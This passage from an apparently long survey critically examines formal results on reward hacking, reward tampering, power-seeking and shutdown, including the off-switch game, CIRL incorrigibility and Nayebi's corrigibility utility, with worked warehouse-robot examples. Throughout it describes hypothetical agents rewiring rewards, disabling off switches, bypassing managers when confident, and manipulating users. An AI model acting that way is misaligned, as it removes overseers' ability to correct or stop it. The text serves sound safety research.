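Both gains are relative to the reference policy, r is the correlation, and the σ's are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from those of the reference policy. If the agent in the three-action example switches from the reference policy to always taking action three, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.67, and the actual gain is 1. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the worst true reward that fits the correlation, and their bound gives exactly 1 in this example.

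Neither bound covers the fourth action, because both require the agent to do only things the reference policy sometimes does. When the agent meets that condition, the bounds give a designer a number, which knowing that a proxy is hackable does not. Laidlaw and colleagues used theirs to justify a training penalty based on χ², and the best penalized policies beat the reference policy in all five environments. However, they chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which designers outside a simulation usually can't do.

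### Maximizing an arbitrary reward

All of this is compatible with reward hacking being only a nuisance, not a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a very capable agent does much worse than a useless one. They study consequentialist rewards, which depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

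Marklund and colleagues start by comparing two robots built without any information about what people want, only one of which is competent. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network will fall over and lie there, which does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. The researchers call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between these two baselines.

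The next step is an information bound. Suppose designers send the agent a message about what they want, and the agent builds its proxy from it. To keep average performance above the threshold, the message must contain at least

(1/a) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))] bits.

T is the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. B is the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary function, plus half a standard deviation. The number a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When a is small, the agent often can't reach the outcomes the designers identified as safe. It then needs many alternatives, more than a short message can identify.

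With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a thousand, the bound is about 290 bytes, or a short paragraph. If a is one in a billion, it is about 290 megabytes, which many companies could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For an agent that writes and runs software, they suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of them. The formula gives a bound that large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, and Marklund and colleagues don't measure how rare they are.

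The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that a blackout is terrible would learn nothing about another blackout that began one second later. A further theorem relaxes this assumption by dividing outcomes into groups. The agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and *a* becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a particular group.

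Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In their simplified case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. This assumption seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running and the safety settings stay as they are", because a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in that group. Then a is close to 1, and the bound falls to about 2.3 bits with the numbers above. A bound that low would no longer support the claim that designers need an impractical amount of information, though it wouldn't prove that a short message is enough.

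Both theorems also assume that what people want is independent of what the agent can achieve. But people often want much of the world to stay as it is, and an agent can usually achieve that by leaving it alone.

Their third theorem, on limited capabilities, shows that however few bits the designers send, some proxy and some level of optimization let the agent do better than the best policy chosen in ignorance. The optimization must be weak enough to keep the agent close to policies chosen in ignorance, and some of those policies must be better than others. This is an existence result for safe optimization. It doesn't establish how much better the agent does, or how designers would find the right level before going past it.

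### Any objective from current pipelines?

According to the paper's abstract, the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". This is fair in one respect, because the mathematics doesn't depend on whether designers wrote the reward in code, learned it from human choices or derived it from a written constitution.

But the theorem also assumes that an agent knows its environment and maximizes the objective, and that outcomes meet the independence conditions. We can learn little about whether these assumptions hold from how a company produced its reward function.

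Marklund and colleagues note that companies often stop training early and then deploy systems with fixed parameters, which do not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective. They leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work. They also classify training a system to imitate people's actions as a different kind of objective, and imitation is a large part of how companies train language models. A more defensible version of the claim is that the results cover any fixed, outcome-based reward, whatever its origin, provided that a sufficiently capable agent maximizes it under the stated conditions.

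The word "fixed" excludes cases where designers see an agent misbehave and change its reward, as they do in practice. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automated this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method compares an agent trained on the proxy with a reference policy, collects preferences between their behaviors, and learns a correction to the proxy. They argue that correcting a few transitions may be enough to restore optimal behavior, and on standard reward-hacking tests their method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

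This doesn't contradict the information bound, because the agent's mistakes showed which corrections it needed. The repair also took place in simulations with simulated preferences, where mistakes do no harm. Repair is less reassuring if the first serious mistake is irreversible, the case Marklund and colleagues worry about. They do recommend continually updating the reward as a possible remedy.

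### Tampering with the reward process

So far the agent has exploited a reward function without changing it. A warehouse robot could instead edit the program that counts its parcels, or scan the same parcel repeatedly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the first problem, tampering with the reward function, from the second, tampering with its input. Skalse and colleagues class both as reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the state recorded its effects.

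Everitt and colleagues argue that agents trained with rewards will often have an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering is a means to more reward. The argument needs five assumptions:

1. The agent chooses its actions to maximize the reward it observes, which may differ from the reward its designers intended.
2. It acts in the same environment that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to agents that learn from stored data, but they don't work this out.
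3. Its actions can affect the reward function or the function's input.
4. Tampering brings in more observed reward than doing the task.
5. The agent is capable enough to discover this.

Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on the numbers. Suppose the robot has ten steps and can earn 1 per step by delivering parcels. It could instead spend three steps editing the program and then collect 5 per step, for a total of 35 instead of 10. But if the program can't send a number above 1, tampering earns only 7, which is less than the robot would earn by delivering parcels.

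Everitt and colleagues analyze such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The diagram for this robot is therefore the same whether tampering earns 35 or 7. Such a diagram can prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper, but it cannot prove that the agent has one. If no path leads from the agent's actions through the reward function to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to change that function, whatever the probabilities are and however capable it becomes.

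This makes the diagrams most useful for checking proposed designs. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend one such design, "current-RF optimization", to keep an agent from tampering with its reward function. The agent rates future outcomes by the reward function it has now. If the robot edited its program, it would deliver at most 7 parcels in the remaining steps, which its present function rates lower than delivering 10. However, such a robot may want to stop people from correcting its reward function later, since it would deliver fewer parcels after the change. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too.

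*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealized agent that has to learn what its goal is. Suppose a robot receives a reward message whenever it delivers a parcel. It could conclude that its goal is to deliver parcels or to have the message sent. Both hypotheses fit everything it has seen. If it finds a way to send the message without delivering a parcel, it still receives the reward, as the second hypothesis predicts. No observation can refute that hypothesis, because the robot learns about its reward only through the message.

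Cohen and colleagues make this argument "given a few assumptions". It ends in tampering only if the agent thinks of the message hypothesis, plans far enough ahead for the reward from tampering to matter, and doesn't begin with too strong a bias toward the parcel hypothesis. How strong is too strong depends on how much reward the agent gives up by testing the message hypothesis. If the robot would lose one parcel by trying to send the message, and success would be worth 100 parcels to it, it will try when it gives the message hypothesis a probability above 1 percent and won't when the probability is lower.

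Tampering must also be possible, and people must fail to prevent it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the argument, notes that the assumption about what an agent can do fails for a system with a very restricted set of actions. It also lists the assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win. This is plausible for chess but less obvious for a contest in which people control the hardware and can change the rules, though a capable enough agent might still win.

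The assumption most open to doubt is that the agent pursues reward at all, since a network trained with rewards may only have learned habits that happened to earn them. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the paper's first author, discusses whether such systems really optimize reward. Answering this would require studying trained networks, because the formal argument starts with an agent that already pursues whatever its reward indicates, which a critic might call circular.

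Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their concerns about each. Some of these approaches remove one of the assumptions. For example, an agent trained to imitate people doesn't maximize reward, and a myopic agent plans over too short a period to gain from tampering.

### Existence, size and frequency

None of these results gives a frequency. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) shows how to estimate one by sampling requirements, such as stopping fully at a stop sign or avoiding rare hazards on the road. Each requirement has its own test situations and a threshold for acceptable performance. The paper's basic measure is the probability that a trained system violates a requirement drawn at random.

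They also prove how much testing is needed to estimate the gap in squared violations between the training requirements and the whole population. With their simplest method, an estimate within 0.1 of the truth at 95 percent confidence takes about 3,500 new requirements, with ten examples of each, plus the same total number of examples from the training requirements. The estimate's usefulness depends on how well the chosen population of requirements reflects what people want.

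| Result | What it ranges over | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1 | All pairs of non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions, on policy sets that contain an open set | Existence of a reversal |
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 2 as corrected | All true rewards, on finite policy sets whose visit counts don't lie on one line | Existence of an unhackable proxy |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | All fixed proxies that omit an attribute, in worlds that meet their conditions | Size: the loss has no limit if the omitted attribute can fall far enough |
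| Laidlaw and colleagues, bound | All policies that stay where the reference policy sometimes goes | Size: a minimum change in true reward |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, experiments | Five chosen environments | Existence, with the size of each loss |
| Marklund and colleagues, information bound | All proxies built from too few bits, averaged over assumed distributions of preferences and environments | Size: average performance below a threshold |
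| Marklund and colleagues, limited capabilities | All limits on the number of bits | Existence of a proxy and a level of optimization that do some good |
| Everitt and colleagues, diagrams | All probabilities that fit a given diagram | Absence of an incentive to tamper, never its presence |
| Cohen and colleagues | Idealized advanced agents that meet the assumptions | Existence of an incentive to tamper |
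| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Requirements sampled from a population, for one trained system | Frequency and average severity of violations |

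## Checking whether the conclusion was built into the assumptions

A critic can accept every step of a proof and still object that the modeler built the conclusion into the assumptions. The three-state warehouse robot blocked its off switch because the modeler gave it a "block" action and rewarded it for running but not for being off. Someone who doubts that real robots would resist shutdown will probably doubt those assumptions too.

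The premises of every valid proof guarantee its conclusion. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses only basic facts about whole numbers, yet people who know those facts can still find the result surprising. Similarly, people could accept Schelling's rules for moving counters without expecting the board to end up so segregated.

A theorist also can't avoid the charge by assuming nothing. Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad builds on Gallow's work to argue that showing that agents will seek power in a harmful sense requires substantive assumptions about those agents. These may cover a system's architecture, its capacity to learn and its training environment.

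A reader can more usefully ask whether the assumptions have independent support and how much reasoning it takes to get from them to the conclusion. In a model where a robot jams its switch because jamming earns a large reward, the assumption about the reward has little independent support, and the conclusion follows from it almost immediately. Cartwright's doubts about results that depend on a model's structure mostly concern whether the assumptions have independent support. To answer these questions, a reader can redescribe the states, trace one assumption through the proof, and replace technical terms with their definitions.

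### Redescribing the states

If describing the same situation differently changes a result, the result depends on the description. This test applies to theorems about "most reward functions" because they count assignments of rewards to states. In the robot example, the robot could comply and go to Off, or refuse and go to Sorting or Packing. It refused under two-thirds of the assignments because there were two working states and only one Off state.

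In the Dreamland example, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a network of harmless sheep-counting states. An agent there can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the robot can stay in any of them. It can still refuse to enter and go to Sorting or Packing instead. If the eleven states have different rewards, the robot goes to the one with the highest reward, which is in Dreamland in nine of eleven cases. The same counting argument that favored avoiding shutdown now favors entering Dreamland.

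Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then developers could remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. If defenders instead say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value all nine states about equally, they give up the counting argument. If an agent treats nine states like one, we have no reason to think it matters that shutdown was a single state. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer.

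Alexander Turner, who led the work on the original theorems, had already replied to a similar objection in *MDPs are not subjective*, an essay on his website. He discusses a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost is about to catch the player. A critic might say that the "game over" state is really 5 googolplex different states, so most reward functions favor dying. Turner agrees that this would follow if there were that many states, but argues that the critic can't choose the number, because the task and the way the program represents it determine that. If the program receives only game screens, its reward can't distinguish between two endings that produce the same screen.

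This is a good reply to someone who only relabels the states on paper. But Thorstad imagines giving the agent a different environment. If the robot's sensors could tell the nine states apart, Turner's reasoning implies that optimal policies would tend to enter Dreamland.

Accepting that conclusion may weaken the defenders' position less than Thorstad suggests. Dreamland removes the threat only if an agent inside it can't affect anything outside. Otherwise, the agent might protect its power supply so that it could stay there. Defenders can also point out that a count of nine in eleven doesn't forecast what trained robots will do. The original count of two in three doesn't either, so this defense also weakens the prediction that robots will avoid shutdown.

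Defenders could also stop counting states and count the differences that affect an agent's rewards. The answer then depends on which differences those are:

| What the rewards distinguish | Cases in which the robot enters Dreamland |
|---|---|
| All eleven states | 9 of 11 |
| Nine ways of counting sheep, and work in general | 9 of 10 |
| Counting sheep, sorting and packing | 1 of 3 |
| Counting sheep and work in general | 1 of 2 |

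This makes the count less arbitrary, because a fact about the training setup determines which row applies. But Turner's point about how a program represents its task shows only which differences a reward *could* track. Researchers would have to study trained agents to learn which differences affect the agents' preferences. The original count of two in three gives as much weight to the difference between sorting and packing as to the difference between working and being off, and a real robot's preferences might depend much more on one than the other.

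Some shutdown results pass this test easily. The robot whose goal was to deliver a parcel scored 2.5 by jamming its switch and 0 by complying. If we divide "off" into nine states that each score 0, jamming still scores 2.5 more than complying.

### An action that pays more than everything else

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, contains a theorem about misbehavior and several about safe behavior. The first is the "no-go" result that no single reward can meet all five demands of Soares and colleagues across a class of environments. Every environment in that class has three special features:

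- An OFF action ends the run, and the agent earns 0 from then on.
- A REWIRE action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

Suppose the largest ordinary reward is 1, REWIRE gives a reward of 2.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Rewiring is worth 2.1/(1 − 0.9) = 21, while the best ordinary run is worth at most 10, so the agent rewires. It also refuses to shut down, because shutting down is worth 0. Nayebi assumes "by hypothesis" that continuing is worth more than 0, but an agent that can rewire always meets that condition.

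The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption about REWIRE and differs little from it. If one action yields more reward than any other, an agent that maximizes reward will take it. Nayebi notes that the theorem also holds in environments that depend on the agent's whole history, because the proof uses only the rewards that follow OFF or REWIRE. This makes the theorem more general, but it also confirms that the rest of the environment has little effect on the result.

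The agent would rewire even if the reward for REWIRE were only slightly more than 1. Nayebi needs a factor of two for the part of the proof about catastrophes, which adds a new state that gives half the reward of REWIRE and that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. In the example, this state gives 1.05 per step, still more than any ordinary reward, so the agent is supposed to go through the catastrophe to reach it. But an agent that can rewire gets 2.1 per step without the catastrophe, so this part of the argument works only where the agent can't rewire. The arguments about shutdown and rewiring don't depend on this part.

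The theorem refutes the belief that a single reward function would work in every environment, however bad the opportunities in it. To use the theorem as a warning about a particular system, someone would need separate evidence that the system can tamper with its rewards and that tampering would yield as much reward as the theorem assumes. A cap on rewards can prevent tampering from yielding that much.

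### Paying an agent to wait

Nayebi's proposed solution deserves the same scrutiny. In its simplest version, an assistant has one decision to make. It can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or turn it off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts:

| Part | Possible values | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 10 |
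| Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 8 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution about irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Usefulness at the task | −B to B | 1 |

If B is 1 and the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect is −0.5, the weights satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions. Changing from acting to waiting raises the deference part from −10 to +10, a gain of 20. Waiting never disables the switch, so the assistant loses nothing on that part. In the worst case, it loses 12 on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, a total of 19. Waiting therefore always scores at least 1 higher than acting.

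If the weight on deference were 9, waiting would gain only 18, and this argument would no longer guarantee that the assistant waits. The theorem thus follows from its assumptions about as directly as the no-go result does. The modeler rewards the agent for waiting in the theorem and for tampering in the no-go result.

The model's rules also determine what happens after the assistant waits. If the person chooses OFF, the assistant shuts down, because it has no option to ignore the answer. The theorem shows that the assistant will ask for permission, but its obedience to the reply is an assumption. A real robot might wait, receive a stop order and carry on anyway.

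Nayebi goes beyond these stipulations by allowing for errors. A real assistant would have to learn the five parts from data, and it might not find the best policy. Let ε be the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one, plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. With the weights above, the margins for waiting, truthfulness and caution are 1, 5 and 0.5. The chance that the assistant fails to wait, lies or does something irreversible is then at most

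(1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5) × ε = 3.2ε.

If the shortfall and the largest error are both 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the bound is 16 percent. This result is more informative than the one about a perfect assistant, because designers can use it to work out how accurate the learned parts have to be. An error of 0.01 is small on a scale where waiting gains 20 units, but the guarantee is already fairly weak.

Nayebi also extends the guarantee to assistants that make many decisions and create other agents. Here a further assumption matters a great deal. Each of the three margins must be larger than

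2 × (the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by B) × γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The example weights add up to 30 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below 1/121. Other weights allow a larger γ, but no choice that meets Nayebi's conditions allows one above 0.1. Nayebi acknowledges that putting more weight on deference isn't enough when γ is at least one half, and suggests limiting the size of the rewards to tighten the bound.

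Without a change like this, the guarantee applies only to assistants that heavily discount the future. The three-state robot already complied at any discount factor below 2/3, with no special design. The extended theorem therefore does not yet cover the patient agents that gave people a reason to worry about shutdown.

### Replacing "power" with its definition

A modeler can also build in a conclusion by choosing a convenient definition. Gallow points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is a tautology that power would be useful. By the same reasoning, cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena would be useful, so usefulness in this sense doesn't show that superintelligent robots will seek power.

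This definition also makes power depend on an agent's goals, so unless we know what an agent wants, we can't say what its power would consist of or whether it would leave people with less power.

Other researchers define power as having more options. Gallow accepts that this keeps "power is useful" from being a tautology, but the claim might then be false. More options take longer to consider, and other people may resent whoever has them. Gallow is also unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because even when power would be useful, pursuing it may not be worth the time and risk.

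Tarsney responds to the charge that his results are trivial. His definitions don't depend on what a particular agent wants, and he says his results are tautologies only in the sense that all mathematical truths might be. He concedes that the simplest results are fairly elementary, such as the one about inclusion, where one position offers everything another does and more.

He compares these results to the statistician I. J. Good's 1960s theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Suppose a robot earns 5 for finding a parcel but has time to search only one shelf. The parcel is on the left shelf with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4. If the robot searches the left shelf, it earns 3 on average. If a free scan first shows it where the parcel is, it earns 5. The scan can't make it worse off, since it could search the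 left shelf whatever the scan showed.

Good's theorem is also easy to prove, and real information is almost never free. People still find the theorem useful because it explains why a scan has value and how much a robot should give up for one (here, up to 2). Tarsney argues that results about idealized power can be informative in the same way. He treats information as a kind of power, because an agent that learns something can still do whatever it would have done otherwise, so the set of lotteries it can choose from never shrinks.

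The comparison is a good answer to the claim that elementary results must be uninteresting, but it doesn't fully resolve the birthday candle example. Free candles that an agent can ignore may also add to the lotteries it can choose from, in which case they count as power in the sense of inclusion. Interiority would exclude them because they don't help with most goals. Money and computing power come closer to meeting that stronger condition, but the definition can't show that AI agents would seek money. Evidence for that has to come from the choices they will actually face.

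Readers can test a summary by replacing a key term with its definition. "Agents tend to seek power" becomes "agents with randomly generated goals are more likely to choose a position that offers a wider range of lotteries." The second sentence doesn't mention people. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower humanity: by holding illegitimate power over people, by leaving them unable to build flourishing lives, or by taking away their influence over civilization's key decisions. As Thorstad points out in discussing the theorems of Turner and colleagues, it isn't obvious that any of these follows from an agent having more options.

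### Specifications and forecasts

Suppose an engineer specifies that an elevator door must reopen when something blocks it, and then proves that a certain circuit will make it do so. The engineer isn't assuming the conclusion, because the assumptions are instructions to whoever builds the elevator. Nayebi's reward for waiting is harmless when designers read it as the same kind of instruction. They want an assistant that waits, and they can use the theorem to work out how large that reward must be compared with everything else the assistant is rewarded for.

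Assuming the same reward is a problem in a forecast that future assistants will wait. Nayebi says that once designers have reliable signals for the five parts, the proofs ensure corrigibility "by construction". The quality of the signals is therefore the main thing to check. For deference, Nayebi suggests using the probability that a language model gives to a marker that ends its output. A model could learn to stop writing at the right moment without learning to wait for permission before deleting a file, so researchers would have to test how closely the two behaviors are correlated.

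Assumptions about misbehavior can also serve as specifications. A tester could build a simulated warehouse in which rewiring itself gives a robot more than twice any ordinary reward, and see whether a trained robot does it. The tester doesn't need evidence that such warehouses are common, because the test is about the robot, but someone who predicts that commercial robots will rewire themselves needs evidence about the opportunities they will have.

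It is sometimes unclear who controls an assumption. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent can use up resources in one region of the universe to improve another. If the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 3, the agent gains 2 for every unit of resources it moves away from people. Swapping the weights gives it the same gain for moving resources toward them. Thorstad objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight on the human region, and says designers could easily make it high.

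The objection is right about the model, where the weight is a number somebody chooses. A trained network may have no such number to set, and how much it cares about people may depend on what it happened to learn. In that case, assuming a high weight requires as much evidence as assuming a low one.

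## Weighing existence proofs of safe behavior

Nayebi's assistant waits for permission because its designer rewards it for waiting. In an older model, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot leaves its off switch alone without any such reward. It tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, so it can learn from the person's decision to switch it off.

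### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot's goal is to make the person's payoff as large as possible. It moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
2. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
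3. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

Suppose a warehouse robot could rearrange the shelves overnight. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the manager would like the new layout, which would make the action worth 10. Otherwise the manager would hate it, making the action worth −10.

| Robot's choice | Manager would like it (60%) | Manager would hate it (40%) | Average |
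|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless manager | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A faultless manager stops exactly the actions that would do harm. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it never does worse than the other two options. It does strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Good's theorem about free information uses the same reasoning.

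The robot has a reason to wait only because the manager's decision depends on U. If a power cut stopped the robot half the time, regardless of U, waiting would earn only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. The theorem refutes the belief that every expected-utility maximizer has a reason to disable its off switch if staying on would help it reach its goal.

Real managers make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting earns

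0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than the 2 from acting only when e is below 0.4. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans toward acting, it waits as long as the manager is less likely than the robot to be wrong. So a robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan won't wait for a manager who is wrong 2 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discussed such mistakes in the original paper. They didn't think a robot should always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the robot uses its own estimates to decide when to defer, so if it is overconfident, it may not defer to a competent manager either.

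### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed the person's mistakes by assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the person's errors follow a particular formula. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allowed any beliefs and any pattern of errors. They found that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case.

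Wrongly stopping a good action and wrongly allowing a bad one can therefore have different effects. If the manager makes the first error with probability x and the second with probability y, waiting earns 6(1 − x) − 4y. With a nervous manager who stops every bad action and 70 percent of the good ones, waiting earns 1.8, less than the 2 the robot earns by acting, so it acts without asking. With a careless manager who allows everything, waiting also earns 2, so the robot has no reason to bypass the manager.

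Wängberg and colleagues fit mistakes into standard game theory by treating an erring person as someone who tries to get the worst result. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive and instead model people who have trouble telling similar options apart. The objection doesn't affect the calculation above, which uses only how often the manager errs. Their model also supports the central idea, because in it a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

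Even a very small error rate can be enough to stop a robot from deferring. In an example from Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a faultless Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

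40.5 − 41ε,

so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2 percent.

Neth accepts that if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable, Rob is right not to ask, because Alice's answer would do more harm than good. But the reason for making AI agents uncertain about human preferences was that nobody knows how to write those preferences down correctly, and designers may find it just as hard to give an agent the right initial beliefs about them. This seems to be the most serious problem for the off-switch game as a solution, because the robot's deference then depends on designers solving the kind of specification problem that its uncertainty was supposed to avoid.

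Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A robot that waits is committed to following the manager's answer. Suppose instead that the shelf robot could hear the answer and then choose what to do, and that the manager is wrong 45 percent of the time. The robot would lose nothing by asking, but after a "no" it would still assign a 55 percent chance to the manager liking the new layout, so it would move the shelves anyway.

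Some agents might not even want the answer. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it. Neth adds that perfect updating takes too much computation for real machines, and that a sophisticated agent would probably know it can't update perfectly.

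### When the robot is wrong or knows more

The robot itself can also contain a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In this framework, a machine learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them. In the example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate 54 instead of −50.

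In 5 percent of cases, the plan is terrible but the robot rates it as excellent and carries it out even if the person tells it to shut down. These cases lower the person's average result by 2.5, and no other case can yield more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever instructions they give. The robot is uncertain about the person's preferences but not about its own formula, which no instruction can correct.

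Carey found that the person can gain 0.9 on average if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. Hard-coding fails if the robot can take a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the program is badly wrong. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module.

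Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that a robot may have a reason not to defer even if neither side makes a mistake. An AI assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

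| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still says yes only on version 2.0, and the average rises to

(3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

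If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, it would not need to bypass them. The person could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved in general that always deferring is an optimal policy if the person knows everything the AI knows.

Giving people more information can make an assistant defer to them less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant does better to run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person has less control. Garber and colleagues leave open whether cases like these are common in the real world.

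Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, studied the game when it continues after the first decision. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad, but it stays on so that it can propose the other one. It accepts shutdown again if the person can also answer "wait", because the person would then say "shut down" only if they meant it.

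Asking also takes people's time, so a robot may skip the question when it is fairly sure of the answer. Freedman and Gleave note that their disobedient robots mostly pause or act cautiously, and rarely do what the person has just forbidden. This is somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't apply to Carey's robot with the sign error.

Each of these models changes one of the original theorem's assumptions, so none of them contradicts it. But they do refute the broader claim that an agent will always defer if it is uncertain about what people want.

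### Conditions that guarantee a benefit

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) asked what an agent would have to do for a person to benefit from it, without assuming anything about the agent's beliefs or goals. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could manipulate a user into staying or respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window.

They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

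- Obedience: it shuts down whenever the person asks, and so do any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: it makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse on average than stopping, given what the person knows. The person may also ask at other times.
- Caution: shutting it down would not leave the person below a neutral level of utility, on average.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least neutral. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

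Caution is needed because a robot can harm a vigilant manager without ever disobeying. Suppose a robot takes over a warehouse's refrigeration, so that switching it off would leave the manager 20 worse off than having no robot, while leaving it on would leave the manager 10 worse off. A vigilant manager then leaves it on to avoid the larger loss.

The nervous manager from the earlier example counts as vigilant, because vigilance allows unnecessary shutdowns. An obedient robot would earn 1.8 on average with this manager, which is above neutral, as the theorem guarantees. The robot in the off-switch game would bypass the manager to earn 2. A designer who wants a guarantee of control would have to accept earning 0.2 less on average.

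An AI can also be useful to people without being under their control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user into giving the wrong order, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of the order. The user gets a good result but has no control, and would be worse off if they simply wanted the chatbot to obey. Carey and Everitt proved that the agent's obedience and people's vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for the outcome to stay at least as good as shutdown when people change their minds, provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

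The guarantee concerns only the total, so it is weaker than it may sound. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and the total might still be positive.

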